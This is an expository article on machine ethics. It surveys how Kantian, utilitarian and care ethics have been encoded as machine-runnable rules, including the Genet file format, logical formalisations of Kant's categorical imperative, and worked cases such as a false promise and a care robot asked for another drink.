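# Executable ethics profiles: Kantian, utilitarian and care ethics written as rules a machine can run

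## What an executable ethics profile contains

An executable ethics profile is a file or program that represents a moral theory in a form a computer can apply. It lists the theory's principles, gives a test for whether an option breaks each one, and specifies what to do when principles conflict or when a violation has already happened. No standard goes by that name, and most published systems that fit the description have only some of these parts. They belong to machine ethics, a field in which computer scientists and philosophers try to build moral considerations into machines. Researchers in the field have mostly used duty-based ethics, such as Immanuel Kant's, and theories that judge acts by their results, such as utilitarianism. Care ethics, which starts from relationships between particular people, has received far less attention.

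A person writes the rules in an ethics profile, so a reader who dislikes a verdict can find the line responsible and change it. A moral classifier instead learns from many labelled examples, and training picks out whatever pattern separates the acceptable ones from the rest. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) warn in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, that such a system may learn the wrong rules or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. Training by numerical reward also tends to introduce a moral theory without stating it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that rewards attached to outcomes fit naturally with the view that outcomes alone make an act right.

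A code of conduct, such as the Hippocratic oath or a company's rulebook, is closer to an ethics profile. It sets out duties and prohibitions on the authority of a profession or an employer, and a programmer can turn many of them into rules without asking what justifies them. A profile of a moral theory has to draw on the theory's account of why acts are right or wrong. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, similarly distinguish normative ethics, which they treat as mostly a case-by-case process of thought, from a moral code, which states what is right or wrong, and from norms, which state what is compulsory or prohibited.

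### The three theories in outline

Kant held that morality rests on one command, the categorical imperative, which binds all rational beings whatever they want. He stated it in several ways. The universal-law formula tells a person to act only on a maxim that she could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle she acts on, and it includes both the act and its purpose. The humanity formula forbids treating anyone, oneself included, merely as a means. Someone who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep violates both formulas, because promises would be worthless if everybody made them that way, and because the lender had no chance to agree to what was really happening. Purposes matter a great deal to a Kantian. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John tries to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work and, on Kant's view, acts wrongly even though he is misinformed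 and ends up telling her the truth.

Utilitarians judge an act by how much good it produces for everyone it affects, counting each person's good equally. Jeremy Bentham, who set out the theory in the late eighteenth century, took the good to be happiness, while many later writers take it to be the satisfaction of people's preferences. Utilitarians also disagree about what to evaluate. Act utilitarians compare the acts open to a person and require the best one. Rule utilitarians ask which rules would do the most good if people followed them, then judge acts by those rules, so a rule against stealing can forbid a theft that would have done some good on its own.

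Care ethics took its modern form in the 1980s, in the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. It starts from relationships of dependence, such as those between a child and a parent or a patient and a nurse. What the carer owes depends on the particular person's needs and the history between them, and to work it out the carer has to pay attention and respond to how that person receives the help. Most care ethicists doubt that a single principle could settle such questions from outside the relationship, which makes care ethics less like a list of rules than Kantian or utilitarian ethics.

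### Machine ethics before language models

The term "machine ethics" goes back to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop, but researchers first met to discuss implementations at a symposium in 2005. Around that time Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built Jeremy, a program named after Bentham. It asked its user how much pleasure each action would bring to each person, then added up the answers. Other groups wrote duties as logical rules, for medical advice or for military robots. By 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues had listed fifteen duty-based systems, nine that judged by consequences, and various mixtures. Only about a tenth of the systems relied purely on learning, and over half of their authors offered no evaluation or only an informal one. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that a recent trend towards reinforcement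 learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has sidelined the philosophical literature that once guided the field.

The systems most like profiles came from a group of researchers in France who wrote logic programs, which are sets of facts and if-then rules from which a solver derives conclusions. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, divided their program into a theory of the good and a theory of the right. The first holds moral values and rules, such as "being generous is good". The second holds principles for choosing an act once its good and bad sides are known, and an order of preference among those principles. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, kept this division and added two underlying models without moral content,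 one for how events unfold and one for what causes what.

Berreby and colleagues then showed why the division matters. A doctor must choose among three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20. Beta cures 30 and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, and 30 of its cures depend on organs from the patients who died. If the good is helpfulness, each cure counts as +1 and each death as −1. The net scores are −5, 5 and 20, and the act-utilitarian rule permits only Gamma. The programmers then keep that rule but change the theory of the good to respect for the right to life. Each patient whom the treatment does not kill now counts as +1, cured or not, and each death still counts as −1. The scores become 60, 50 and 40, and the same rule permits only Alpha. A file labelled "utilitarian" is therefore incomplete without a definition of the good, and two files with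 that label can produce opposite recommendations.

### The parts and the order in which they run

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a small reasoner, written in C, that uses most of these parts. One of its examples is a very old problem in which an attacker asks for a person's location and the machine can tell the truth or give false information.

A profile starts with a list of moves, the options open to the agent. Bonnemains and colleagues include doing nothing, since an agent that stands by while others act has also made a decision. The agent can choose only from this list. Drechsler and Plump's reasoner compares two moves and ranks the lie higher. Cointe and colleagues, who treat much the same case, add a third move, refusing to answer, and their agent refuses. The two programs apply different principles, so the extra move does not fully explain the different results.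 But Drechsler and Plump's program would also rank a refusal above the lie if refusing put nobody in danger, because the refusal would then break no principle.

The classification step comes next and turns the situation into symbols that the profile can read. Drechsler and Plump use six yes-or-no fields for each move, including `deliberate_lie` and `endanger_human_life`. A person or another program has to fill these in, and the reasoner cannot check the answers. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27 percent of the systems they surveyed processed their input automatically, while the rest needed a person to prepare it.

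Each violation rule then takes the symbols and returns whether, or how far, a move breaks a principle. In the C program, the rule for truthfulness is a single line that returns "true" when the lie field is set. Some principles need a finer scale. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, distinguish norms, which conduct either meets or breaks, from values, which it promotes or damages to some degree. They model norms as constraints to satisfy and values as quantities to maximise, and describe the resulting models as simplified by design. A Kantian profile will mostly need yes-or-no tests, whereas a utilitarian one depends on degrees.

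The engine can then use these results to compare the moves. Drechsler and Plump rank protection of life above truthfulness, so the engine chooses the lie, although no line in their file explicitly permits lying to save a life. A utilitarian profile would compare the moves by adding up scores instead.

The comparison yields a verdict of allowed, forbidden, required or undecided. A profile also needs a default for moves that none of its principles mention. Sileno and Zurek describe a permissive default, which accepts anything not forbidden, and a restrictive one, which accepts only what the principles expressly permit or require. Under the restrictive default, a machine with the same principles will reject any move they don't mention. Drechsler and Plump's program returns "undecided" when two moves break the same number of principles at every level of priority. They left out a tie-breaker because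 they think a hidden one would give a false impression of certainty. Bonnemains and colleagues likewise allow "undetermined" as a third judgement beside acceptable and unacceptable.

An allowed move can still break a norm. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a study of simulated rescue vehicles, a vehicle may cross a hazard zone, but the crossing counts as a norm violation and adds time. Likewise, the lie to the attacker is the best move available but is still recorded as a breach of truthfulness.

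The last part, the repair action, would start from that record. It specifies what the agent should do once it foresees a violation or has committed one, such as substituting another move, changing the plan, disclosing the violation or compensating for it. After the lie, it might require the agent to correct the false statement once the danger has passed. Logicians use the term contrary-to-duty obligations for duties that take effect when an agent breaks another duty. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) handles them with weights, set so that breaking both the original duty and the follow-up duty always counts as worse than breaking only the original.

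The profile itself is the part of the system that an owner could replace. Drechsler and Plump store principles and priorities in a table, separate from the engine that reads it, so two institutions can run the same engine on different tables and get different decisions. Their illustrative table has eight entries, from protection of life down to keeping commitments, and they say they don't intend its order to be universal. Because the table doesn't represent a particular ethical theory, it is closer to a code of conduct.

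### Genet, a file format for moral theories

Genet, short for General Ethical Theory, is the closest published equivalent to a file format for whole ethical theories. Rautenbach and Keet (2020) designed it in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* to address two problems. A machine that follows one fixed theory will act against the convictions of people who hold another, and a machine that stored each person's moral opinions one by one would need gigabytes per person. A Genet file names a theory and records the owner's variations on it in a few kilobytes of XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with a tag.

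The design has three layers. The top layer defines the fields that any moral theory must fill. The middle layer holds base theories, of which Rautenbach and Keet wrote four: utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and a Christian divine command theory built on the ten commandments. The bottom layer holds the instance, which is one person's or organisation's version of a base theory. The base theory fixes some fields and leaves others for the owner to set. Nobody may alter the instance once the machine is running, and any change counts as a new theory, because small edits can produce very different verdicts.

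Two of their instances show what the fields contain. One belongs to Mia, an injured alcoholic looked after by a care robot. The other belongs to the Doe family, whose smart home has detected their teenage daughter smoking marijuana.

| Field | What it records | Mia's Kantianism | The Does' utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentiality | Whether results, rather than acts, carry the moral weight | False | True |
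| Agent | The party for whom the machine reasons | Mia | The family |
| Patient kinds | Who counts morally | Humans | Humans |
| Influence threshold: substances | Tolerance for requests made while intoxicated, 0 to 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Influence threshold: external events | The same for grief, crime and the like | 0 | 50 |
| Principles | What the theory counts as good or bad | Two | Five |
| Permitted changes | What the owner may do to the list of principles | None | Remove |

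The agent field alone can determine the outcome of a case. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects violence between parents. If the agent is the family, the system may conclude that it should call the police. If the agent is the abusive husband, it may conclude that it should keep him safe and call nobody.

The influence thresholds set how strongly a person can be influenced, for example by alcohol, before their requests lose moral weight. At 100, a request keeps its weight however drunk the speaker is, and at 0, any influence reduces it. An egoist version of Mia's file sets the substance threshold at 30. The robot measures her as 85 percent drunk, so her order for another drink carries no weight. Genet has no other thresholds, so an owner cannot, for example, set a risk of harm above which an action is forbidden.

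Each principle has three attributes: whether the thing it describes is morally good or bad, to whom it applies (the agent, the patients or all), and a short string that names the thing. The whole Kantian list runs to two lines:

```
<principle morality="true" subject="all" specification="universallyWillable"/>
<principle morality="false" subject="all" specification="mereMeans"/>
```

The first represents the universal-law formula and the second the humanity formula. Rautenbach and Keet lock this list because Kant firmly opposed exceptions.

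For utilitarianism they needed an account of what satisfies people, and they took it from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy of needs runs from the bodily to the personal. The list begins:

```
<principle morality="true" subject="all" specification="physiologySatisfaction"/>
<principle morality="true" subject="all" specification="safetySatisfaction"/>
```

Three more principles cover love, esteem and self-actualisation. An owner may delete any of the five principles but may not add any. Someone who does not value love can delete it, and the machine will then maximise every kind of satisfaction except that one. Many philosophers would say that the result is no longer utilitarianism, since the theory requires counting everything that is good for people and lets nobody remove items from the list. Rautenbach and Keet answer that people, philosophers included, commonly hold altered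 versions of the standard theories, so a format for people's actual views has to permit some alteration. That is a fair defence of the bottom layer, but a weaker one of the middle layer, where the file still bears the name of the theory. The paper also describes an attribute that controls these changes, but the schema in its appendix omits it, so a program that checked files against that schema would not enforce the limits.

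The bottom layer also depends on owners knowing which moral theory they hold. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, built three questionnaire tools to identify people's theories and tested them on 20 people. Users found all three acceptably easy to use, but the tools were equally inaccurate at assigning people to theories. Even measures that psychologists had already validated failed to predict the later moral judgements of at least some users. The sample is too small to be more than weak evidence, but the results suggest that many people may have no single theory for a file to record.

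### What Genet leaves out

Genet has no weights or priority order. Rautenbach and Keet give the example of a Christian who must either lie to an axe murderer about where his mother is or let her die. The file contains principles against lying and killing but no way to rank them, so the machine can only report a conflict and stop. Rautenbach and Keet mention weights as a possible extension.

It also deliberately has no exceptions. They argue that if lying is acceptable to save a life, somebody will ask for another exception to prevent serious injury, then one to prevent public humiliation, until the principle is useless. The worry is reasonable, but the lack of exceptions is a problem mainly because there is no ranking either. Drechsler and Plump also include no exceptions in their principles, and their program still reaches a decision about the attacker.

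Genet has no field for repair actions, which are what the agent owes after a violation. It also lacks care ethics, and adding another base theory would not be enough to supply it. The subject of a principle can be the agent, the patients or everyone, but none of these picks out the agent's own mother or a patient the agent has nursed for a year. A care profile would need a field for the relationship itself. Other work has similar gaps. The classification of theories in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey has no category for care ethics. Sileno and Zurek include it as a way of bringing in the perspectives of those affected, but leave the procedures to future work.

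The largest omission is a reasoning engine. Rautenbach and Keet call Genet a static modelling definition, and they tested it by working through three dilemmas with a mock-up of an argument builder. Different theories produced different answers. In the Doe family's case, the utilitarian instance supported telling the police and the egoist one supported telling the parents. This shows that the format can store what such arguments draw on, but not whether a machine could construct them. The string `universallyWillable` names a test that the file does not contain. Another program must work out what Mia's maxim is and what would follow if everyone acted on it, then judge whether a rational person could will the result. Rautenbach and Keet did that reasoning themselves, and concluded from the two Kantian lines that the robot does wrong if it refuses Mia another drink when she is already very drunk.

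## Kant's two tests written as rules

Genet reduces Kant's universal-law formula to the string `universallyWillable`, so some other program has to carry out the test. Attempts to write the test down go back at least to 1976, when Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of the categorical imperative. Thirty years later Tom Powers sketched, but did not build, three kinds of Kantian machine, which are summarised in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020). The machine could sort maxims one at a time into required, permitted and forbidden, reason with rules that new facts can override, or keep a consistent set of maxims and revise the set whenever a new one arrived.

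*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) gives a practical reason for starting with Kant. A utilitarian program needs data on how an act will affect everyone involved, whereas the universal-law formula applies only to the structure of the maxim. A maxim therefore takes up no more room in Singh's system when the act affects a million people than when it affects one. But proving that a maxim fails also requires facts about how people would behave, and the verdict can depend entirely on which facts the programmer supplies.

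### What counts as a contradiction

A maxim includes its purpose, so a company that cuts its pollution out of duty and one that does so for publicity act on different maxims. To apply the universal-law formula, a person imagines a world in which everyone acts on her maxim and checks whether she could still act on it there without contradiction. Whether she would like that world doesn't affect the result. The hard part is defining "contradiction".

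*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) sets out three readings using the example of Karli, who wants to travel but has no money. She is thinking of borrowing from her friend Jan by promising to repay the loan, without intending to do so.

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the act in the imagined world. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would disappear, and Karli could not make a promise at all. This test works for acts that depend on a convention, but not for killing, which stays possible however many people do it. Singh's example is a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep, which would still be conceivable if every mother did it.

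The teleological reading assumes that rational agents have certain purposes by nature, and a maxim fails if it conflicts with one of them. Murder would be wrong because a world of murderers would frustrate our natural purpose of happiness. Anyone who uses this reading has to accept that people have natural purposes and say what they are.

The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend a practical reading, in which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted that way. Jan wouldn't believe Karli in a world of false promisers, so the promise would bring in no money. The sleepless mother's maxim fails too, because she needs to be alive to sleep, and in a world where mothers killed noisy infants she could not have counted on surviving her own infancy.

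Olson and Singh both adopt the practical reading. "Would this still work?" is a question about causes and effects, so it is much easier to program than "can anyone conceive of this?"

### The false promise, step by step

Olson's system is called FULL, for Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It adds a few operators to ordinary first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". `Does` links an agent to an action. `Wills` links an agent to a state of affairs that she is committed to bringing about. `Causes` links doing something, or omitting it, to a result. `For` links an act to the purpose behind it, and so expresses a maxim. Karli's looks like this:

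```
For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )
```

A few inference rules define these operators. Anyone who acts for a purpose performs the act, wills the purpose and, if she is rational, believes that the act is a cause of the purpose. Nobody wills a thing and its opposite. Whoever wills something also wills everything that follows from it. This last rule is strong, since a patient who wills to have a tooth filled then also wills any pain that the filling entails. Olson defends it by arguing that an agent can't commit herself to a result, know what it entails, and not be committed to what it entails. Philosophers who distinguish what a person aims at from what she merely foresees will not accept this argument, and the proofs below rely on the rule repeatedly.

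Karli's maxim mentions two particular people, so it has to become a law for everyone. Olson does this by replacing names with variables. The agent's name, and any name that occurs in the purpose, turns into "every". A name that occurs only in the act turns into "some". In words and symbols mixed, the result is:

```
for every agent x:
    if Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x))
    then for some agent y: Does(x, falsePromise(y))
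```

Under this law, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Without the "some", they would all make that false promise to Jan.

The test then has three steps. Karli wills a world in which this law holds. She also wills to act on her own maxim in that world. If the two together lead to a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible. To find one, Olson supplies three facts about the world:

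1. Somebody other than Karli wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay brings in travel money only if the person who hears it believes it.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

Fact 1 and the law imply that somebody else makes a false promise, so Karli wills a world that contains one. Nobody in that world believes promises to repay (fact 3), so such promises, including Karli's, don't bring in travel money (fact 2). Karli therefore wills that her promise does not cause her to have the money. But acting on her maxim commits her to the view that it does. The rules exclude willing both, so FULL rejects her maxim, as Kant would have wanted.

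The decisive premise is fact 3, that one broken promise anywhere ends all belief in promises everywhere. As a statement about people, this is false, because lenders keep lending even though they know some borrowers cheat.

The premise is also so strong that the contradiction no longer depends on the universal law. If Karli ignores the law and wills only her own maxim, she still wills a world that contains a false promise, because acting on the maxim means making one. Facts 3 and 2 then apply as before and produce the contradiction, even though nobody else has lied. If the background facts recorded a single false promise by anyone, even a sincere promise to repay would fail the test under the same premises, because nobody would believe it.

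Olson acknowledges this weakness and proposes adding quantifiers for "few" and "most", because "all" and "some" can't express that practices such as promising survive occasional abuse. With the new quantifiers, fact 3 could be that people stop believing promises once most borrowers lie. Karli's lie alone would then leave trust intact, but the universal law would destroy it if enough people wanted travel money. Kant's test depends on this contrast between one person lying and everyone lying, which FULL's version of the false promise doesn't yet contain.

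### Murder, and never helping anyone

In Olson's second case, the law does matter. Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and hold it securely. Olson assumes that murder secures a job only for someone whom nobody else is murdering, and that at least one other person wants to be hired over Karli. Under the law, everyone kills their rivals for a job, so that person kills Karli and she can't hold the job. Her own act would not have stopped her from holding it, because it kills Jan and leaves Karli alive.

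Olson contrasts the murderer with a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. The physical act may be the same, but the surgeon's maxim passes because the patients would still live if every surgeon acted on it. FULL therefore doesn't need the written exception for surgery that a "do not harm" rule would need.

FULL can also permit murder, depending on the killer's purpose. Suppose that Karli hates Jan and only wants Jan dead. She has no job to hold afterwards and doesn't need to survive, so the premise about secure jobs doesn't apply to her. Killing Jan would still achieve her purpose in a world where everyone killed the people they hated, so FULL would permit the murder unless a programmer found another fact to add.

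In the third case, Karli never helps anyone so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if her rule were a universal law, nobody would help anybody. Olson adds that everyone needs some help to stay alive, as an infant or when ill. Karli therefore wills a world in which she is dead, but she has to be alive to will anything.

Kant gave this sort of failure a separate name. In the promise and murder cases, the contradiction concerns whether the act achieves its purpose. Kantians call that a contradiction in conception, and it yields a strict duty never to do the act, though philosophers disagree about where murder belongs, as Olson notes. When the contradiction concerns something an agent must have in order to will anything, they call it a contradiction in the will. It yields a wider duty, here to help some people some of the time. FULL can distinguish the two kinds of contradiction,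 but a simple list of prohibitions would lose the distinction.

FULL is designed to account for the purpose of an act, but it attaches the wrong purpose to its only positive duty. It defines an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for that same purpose is impermissible. Karli may not leave everyone unhelped for the sake of leisure, so the definition obliges her to help somebody *for the sake of leisure*. Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, says that we must help people in need "for the sake of their happiness and without hoping for anything". A separate definition of obligation could probably fix this.

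Olson worked out the three proofs by hand, and each ends in a contradiction, which a computer can report once it finds it. To permit a maxim, a program has to prove that no contradiction follows, and no procedure can always do that for first-order logic. A search that has found nothing may just need more time. Olson treats a maxim as impermissible unless someone can prove it permissible, so a cautious implementation could forbid a lot of harmless behaviour.

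### Singh's theorem prover

Singh's system runs on a computer. It uses José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic deontic logic, a logic of duty whose basic statement is "A is obligatory in context B". Other researchers had already written this logic into Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can search for them. Singh added the universal-law formula as an axiom, in about 100 lines of code.

A maxim here has three parts: the circumstances, the act and the goal. To will a maxim is to perform the act whenever the circumstances hold. A maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when the agent acts on it. The axiom prohibits any maxim that stops being effective once everyone wills it. Olson regards the `Causes` operator as an improvement on this definition of effectiveness, because two things can occur together without one causing the other.

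Isabelle includes a tool, Nitpick, that looks for small counterexamples. Singh used it to confirm that the original logic did not already imply the universal-law formula, and that adding the formula did not make the logic inconsistent. The second check also showed that the axiom is consistent only if it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Singh had found no discussion of this condition among Kant scholars. The condition makes sense, since such a maxim can't guide anybody, and it shows how writing a theory as code can expose an unstated assumption.

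Singh then tried the system on lies and jokes. A lie is a falsehood the speaker knowingly utters for a goal that requires someone to believe it. A joke is also a falsehood, but its goal doesn't require belief. Singh assumes that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. From this, Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited, and it separately proves that joking is permissible. The assumption about trust is much weaker than Olson's fact 3. It doesn't apply to a single liar, only to the case where everyone utters the falsehood, as the universal law supposes.

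Another application concerns a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Korsgaard argues that the murderer must conceal his intentions, so the person at the door is lying to a liar, and everyone could do that without defeating its purpose. (If the murderer announces his plan openly, she recommends refusing to answer.) Singh encodes her main assumptions, for instance that people don't believe a statement they take to be a lie, and Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, these assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition and go "unused in this proof", so Isabelle reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without using her argument.

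Singh wrote eight tests of how faithful the system is to Kant. They check, among other things, that obligations never contradict each other, that an obligation on one person applies to everyone, and that the system can prohibit both conventional acts like promising and natural acts like killing. Singh's version passes all eight, Kroy's passes two, and the logic without any Kantian axiom passes none.

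The score is less impressive than it sounds. Singh adjusted the system throughout development until it passed the tests, so passing them isn't independent evidence. The plain logic was bound to do badly because one test requires a system to be stronger than the plain logic. Most of the tests concern general properties of the theory, and none checks whether the system agrees with Kantian philosophers over a range of new cases.

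### Universal law as an empirical question

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) makes moral judgments depend on facts about the world. Under its generalization principle, an agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with her reasons could act as she does and those reasons would still hold. For example, a shopper might steal a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it. The "test proposition" here is that theft would stay easy even if everyone in his position stole, and the theft is unethical if that proposition is false. Researchers could check by asking shop owners how they would respond. Similarly, ambulance software that switches on the siren for every trip to save time would fail the test if other drivers would start to ignore sirens.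 This is a sensible way to divide the work between philosophers and researchers, but it makes the wrongness of theft depend on what shopkeepers would do. If they were too trusting to react, the theft would pass this principle, and only the paper's other two principles, on utility and autonomy, could still rule it out.

### Describing the maxim

All three systems start from a maxim that somebody else has written, so a skilful description can get a bad act through the test. Philosophers call this tailoring. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If every John Doe did this, hardly anybody would notice, so people would still trust one another and the lies would work. Rejecting the maxim because a person's name is morally irrelevant would require a definition of relevance, which Singh's system lacks. Singh lists this as a limitation.

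Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason. FULL has no slot for "when my name is John Doe", and the rewriting turns names into variables, so no name remains in the act or the purpose either.

The rewriting doesn't remove descriptions, though, because a programmer can write a description as a single predicate, and the rewriting leaves predicates alone. Suppose Karli wants the money for a month of photographing lighthouses by moonlight. The law now covers only people who share this purpose, and there may be almost none. Olson has a partial answer: Karli can never be certain that nobody else shares her aim, so she should assume that at least one other person does. With fact 3 as it stands, one other liar is enough to destroy all trust, so the tailored maxim fails. But fact 3 is false, and if Olson replaces it with the more realistic version about most borrowers, a few liars who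 share Karli's purpose won't destroy trust, and the maxim will pass.

Kim and colleagues give a better answer by requiring the reasons in an action plan to be the most general set of conditions that the agent thinks justify the act. The thief's plan has to mention an item in a shop, not a watch, since he would have taken anything he liked. John Doe presumably doesn't think his name justifies his lie, so it is left out of the plan. This requirement works for people, who can be honest or dishonest about their reasons. It is harder to apply to a machine, whose reasons may be only the conditions a programmer typed into the rule.

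Leaving circumstances out also causes a problem, because they sometimes make a maxim acceptable. Some critics of Kant say that his test forbids a man to marry a man, since nobody would have children if all men did so. As Singh explains, Kantians reply that the critics have described the maxim badly. The man's principle is to marry the person he loves, and everyone could live by that. The circumstance "when I love a man" makes the difference, and in FULL somebody would have to write it into the purpose instead.

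The act needs a description as well. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and that a maxim containing it might well pass. Singh imagines a military drone about to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Somebody has to decide whether to include "next to a hospital" in the maxim, and that decision settles most of the moral question.

Schuessler (2021), in *Kant casuistry and casuistical questions*, explains that for Kant every application of a duty requires judgement, the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. In a profile, that judgement happens in the classification step, before the rules run. Olson accepts much of this, and concedes that FULL reduces the moral intuition people must supply but may not remove it.

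### Means and ends as a causal model

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) turned the humanity formula, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means, into a test on a causal model. They say they were not trying to give the correct interpretation of Kant.

The model lists the actions open to an agent, the background conditions, the possible consequences and the people involved. Equations record what causes what. For example, pressing the switch turns on the light unless the bulb is broken, and the light lets the agent read. One thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Each action has a set of goals, the consequences the agent is aiming at. A table records whom each action or consequence affects, and whether for better or worse.

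With these parts, the definitions are short. A move treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. For being treated as a means, Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings:

- **Reading 1:** the person is affected by the act, or by something that the act causes, and whatever affects her helps to bring about a goal.
- **Reading 2:** the person is affected by the act or by any of its consequences, whether or not that serves a goal.

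A move is permissible if everyone whom it treats as a means is also someone whom it treats as an end.

In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. Alice's happiness causes Celia's, so Bob uses Alice as a means on either reading. His only goal is Celia's happiness, so he doesn't treat Alice as an end, and the act is impermissible. A utilitarian would have no objection, since everybody gains. If Bob also wants Alice to be happy, the programmer adds that to his goals and the act becomes permissible. The example captures the Kantian idea that using a person can be wrong even when it does her no harm.

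The two readings differ on side effects. Suppose a runaway tram will kill five people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. That person's death doesn't help save the five, who would also survive if he jumped clear. Under Reading 1, the agent therefore doesn't use him as a means and may divert the tram. Under Reading 2, the agent uses him as a means because the diversion affects him, and since none of the agent's goals benefits him, diverting the tram is impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean, but they leave the choice to whoever builds the model.

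Their program, part of a software library called HERA, reads a small file with a field for each part of the model, so it comes close to being a Kantian profile. It still needs a source for the entries in those fields. Olson objects that the test ultimately rests on an informal and subjective notion of how people are affected. The goals listed in the file are just as important, because adding one can make a forbidden act permissible. This may be less of a worry with a robot than with a person, provided the file lists the goals the robot's planning software actually uses.

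More seriously, the model has no entry for consent. Lindner and Bentzen accept that their test is very demanding. To pass it, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among his goals, and even someone fighting off a murderer must have the goal of keeping the murderer out of jail. Many Kantians would say the taxi ride is fine because the driver agreed to it. The missing entry also makes the test too lenient. In one example, Bob has his leg amputated to save his life, which is permissible because the goal benefits him. If a surgeon amputated Bob's leg against his will for the same purpose, the file and the verdict would be the same. The false promise fails the test because Alice loses 100 dollars. If Bob lied to get the money but secretly planned to spend it all on a present for her, the lie could pass, though he would still be deceiving her.

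### Mia and the care robot

Rautenbach and Keet describe a good case for testing these rules, in which Mia, an injured alcoholic who is already very drunk, orders another drink from her care robot.

With an egoist profile, the robot refuses to serve Mia another drink. Obeying her would raise her esteem, which is good under this profile, but the drink would also damage her health, which is bad. Mia is well over the profile's threshold for drunkenness, so serving her is optional. Rautenbach and Keet reason that when an act is merely optional, the harm should take priority over the benefit.

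With the Kantian profile, the robot serves Mia her drink. Rautenbach and Keet test refusal against both of Kant's formulas. They find that refusing is universally willable, but that by refusing, the robot treats Mia as a means to its own end of healing her and denies her rational autonomy, which they call "unequivocally wrong by Kant's standards". An action has to pass both tests, so refusing is wrong.

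Several steps in this argument fail even without consulting Kant's own texts. Rautenbach and Keet try to show that refusing is universally willable by imagining a world in which robots always obey their masters, but this universalises obedience rather than refusal. They never put serving the drink through either test, so they can't know that it does any better. They also make no use of the Kantian file's threshold for drunkenness, which Mia far exceeds. And the file names Mia as the agent, because in Genet the machine can't be the agent on whose behalf it reasons. If Mia is the agent, the robot has no "own end" for which to use her. The profile should ask whether Mia, by drinking more, treats *herself* merely as a means, since the `mereMeans` principle applies to the agent as well as to others.

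Kant thought that people could wrong themselves in this way. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he writes that a person who kills himself to escape his troubles disposes of himself "as a mere means to some end of one's own liking". He also treats drunkenness as a breach of duty to oneself. Borges, in *Kant on Eating and Drinking*, quotes his remark that a drunk person is "like a mere animal, not to be treated as a human being". She also cites the philosopher Paul Guyer, who explains that Kant objected because getting drunk, though it may be a free choice, takes away the ability to make further free choices. Bringing Mia another drink out of respect for her rational autonomy would therefore help her suspend that autonomy.

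Kant approved of wine at dinner because it makes people talk, and disapproved of drinks that make them silent and withdrawn. He left open how far a person may accept invitations to banquets that tempt the guests to excess. A rule that banned all alcohol would also misrepresent him, but a very drunk patient who drinks alone is very different from the dinner guests he had in mind.

None of this proves that the robot should refuse, since Mia's breaking a duty to herself doesn't mean that others may stop her. But the charge that refusing uses her as a mere means is weak, because the purpose of refusing is her own recovery. In Lindner and Bentzen's model, the refusal affects her badly, but its goal benefits her and harms nobody, so it treats her as an end and is permissible. Serving her to please her is also permissible, since the damage to her health is a side effect and not a goal. Their rule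 for such situations is to choose the permissible move whose goals benefit the most people. Here each move benefits one person, so the robot could do either.

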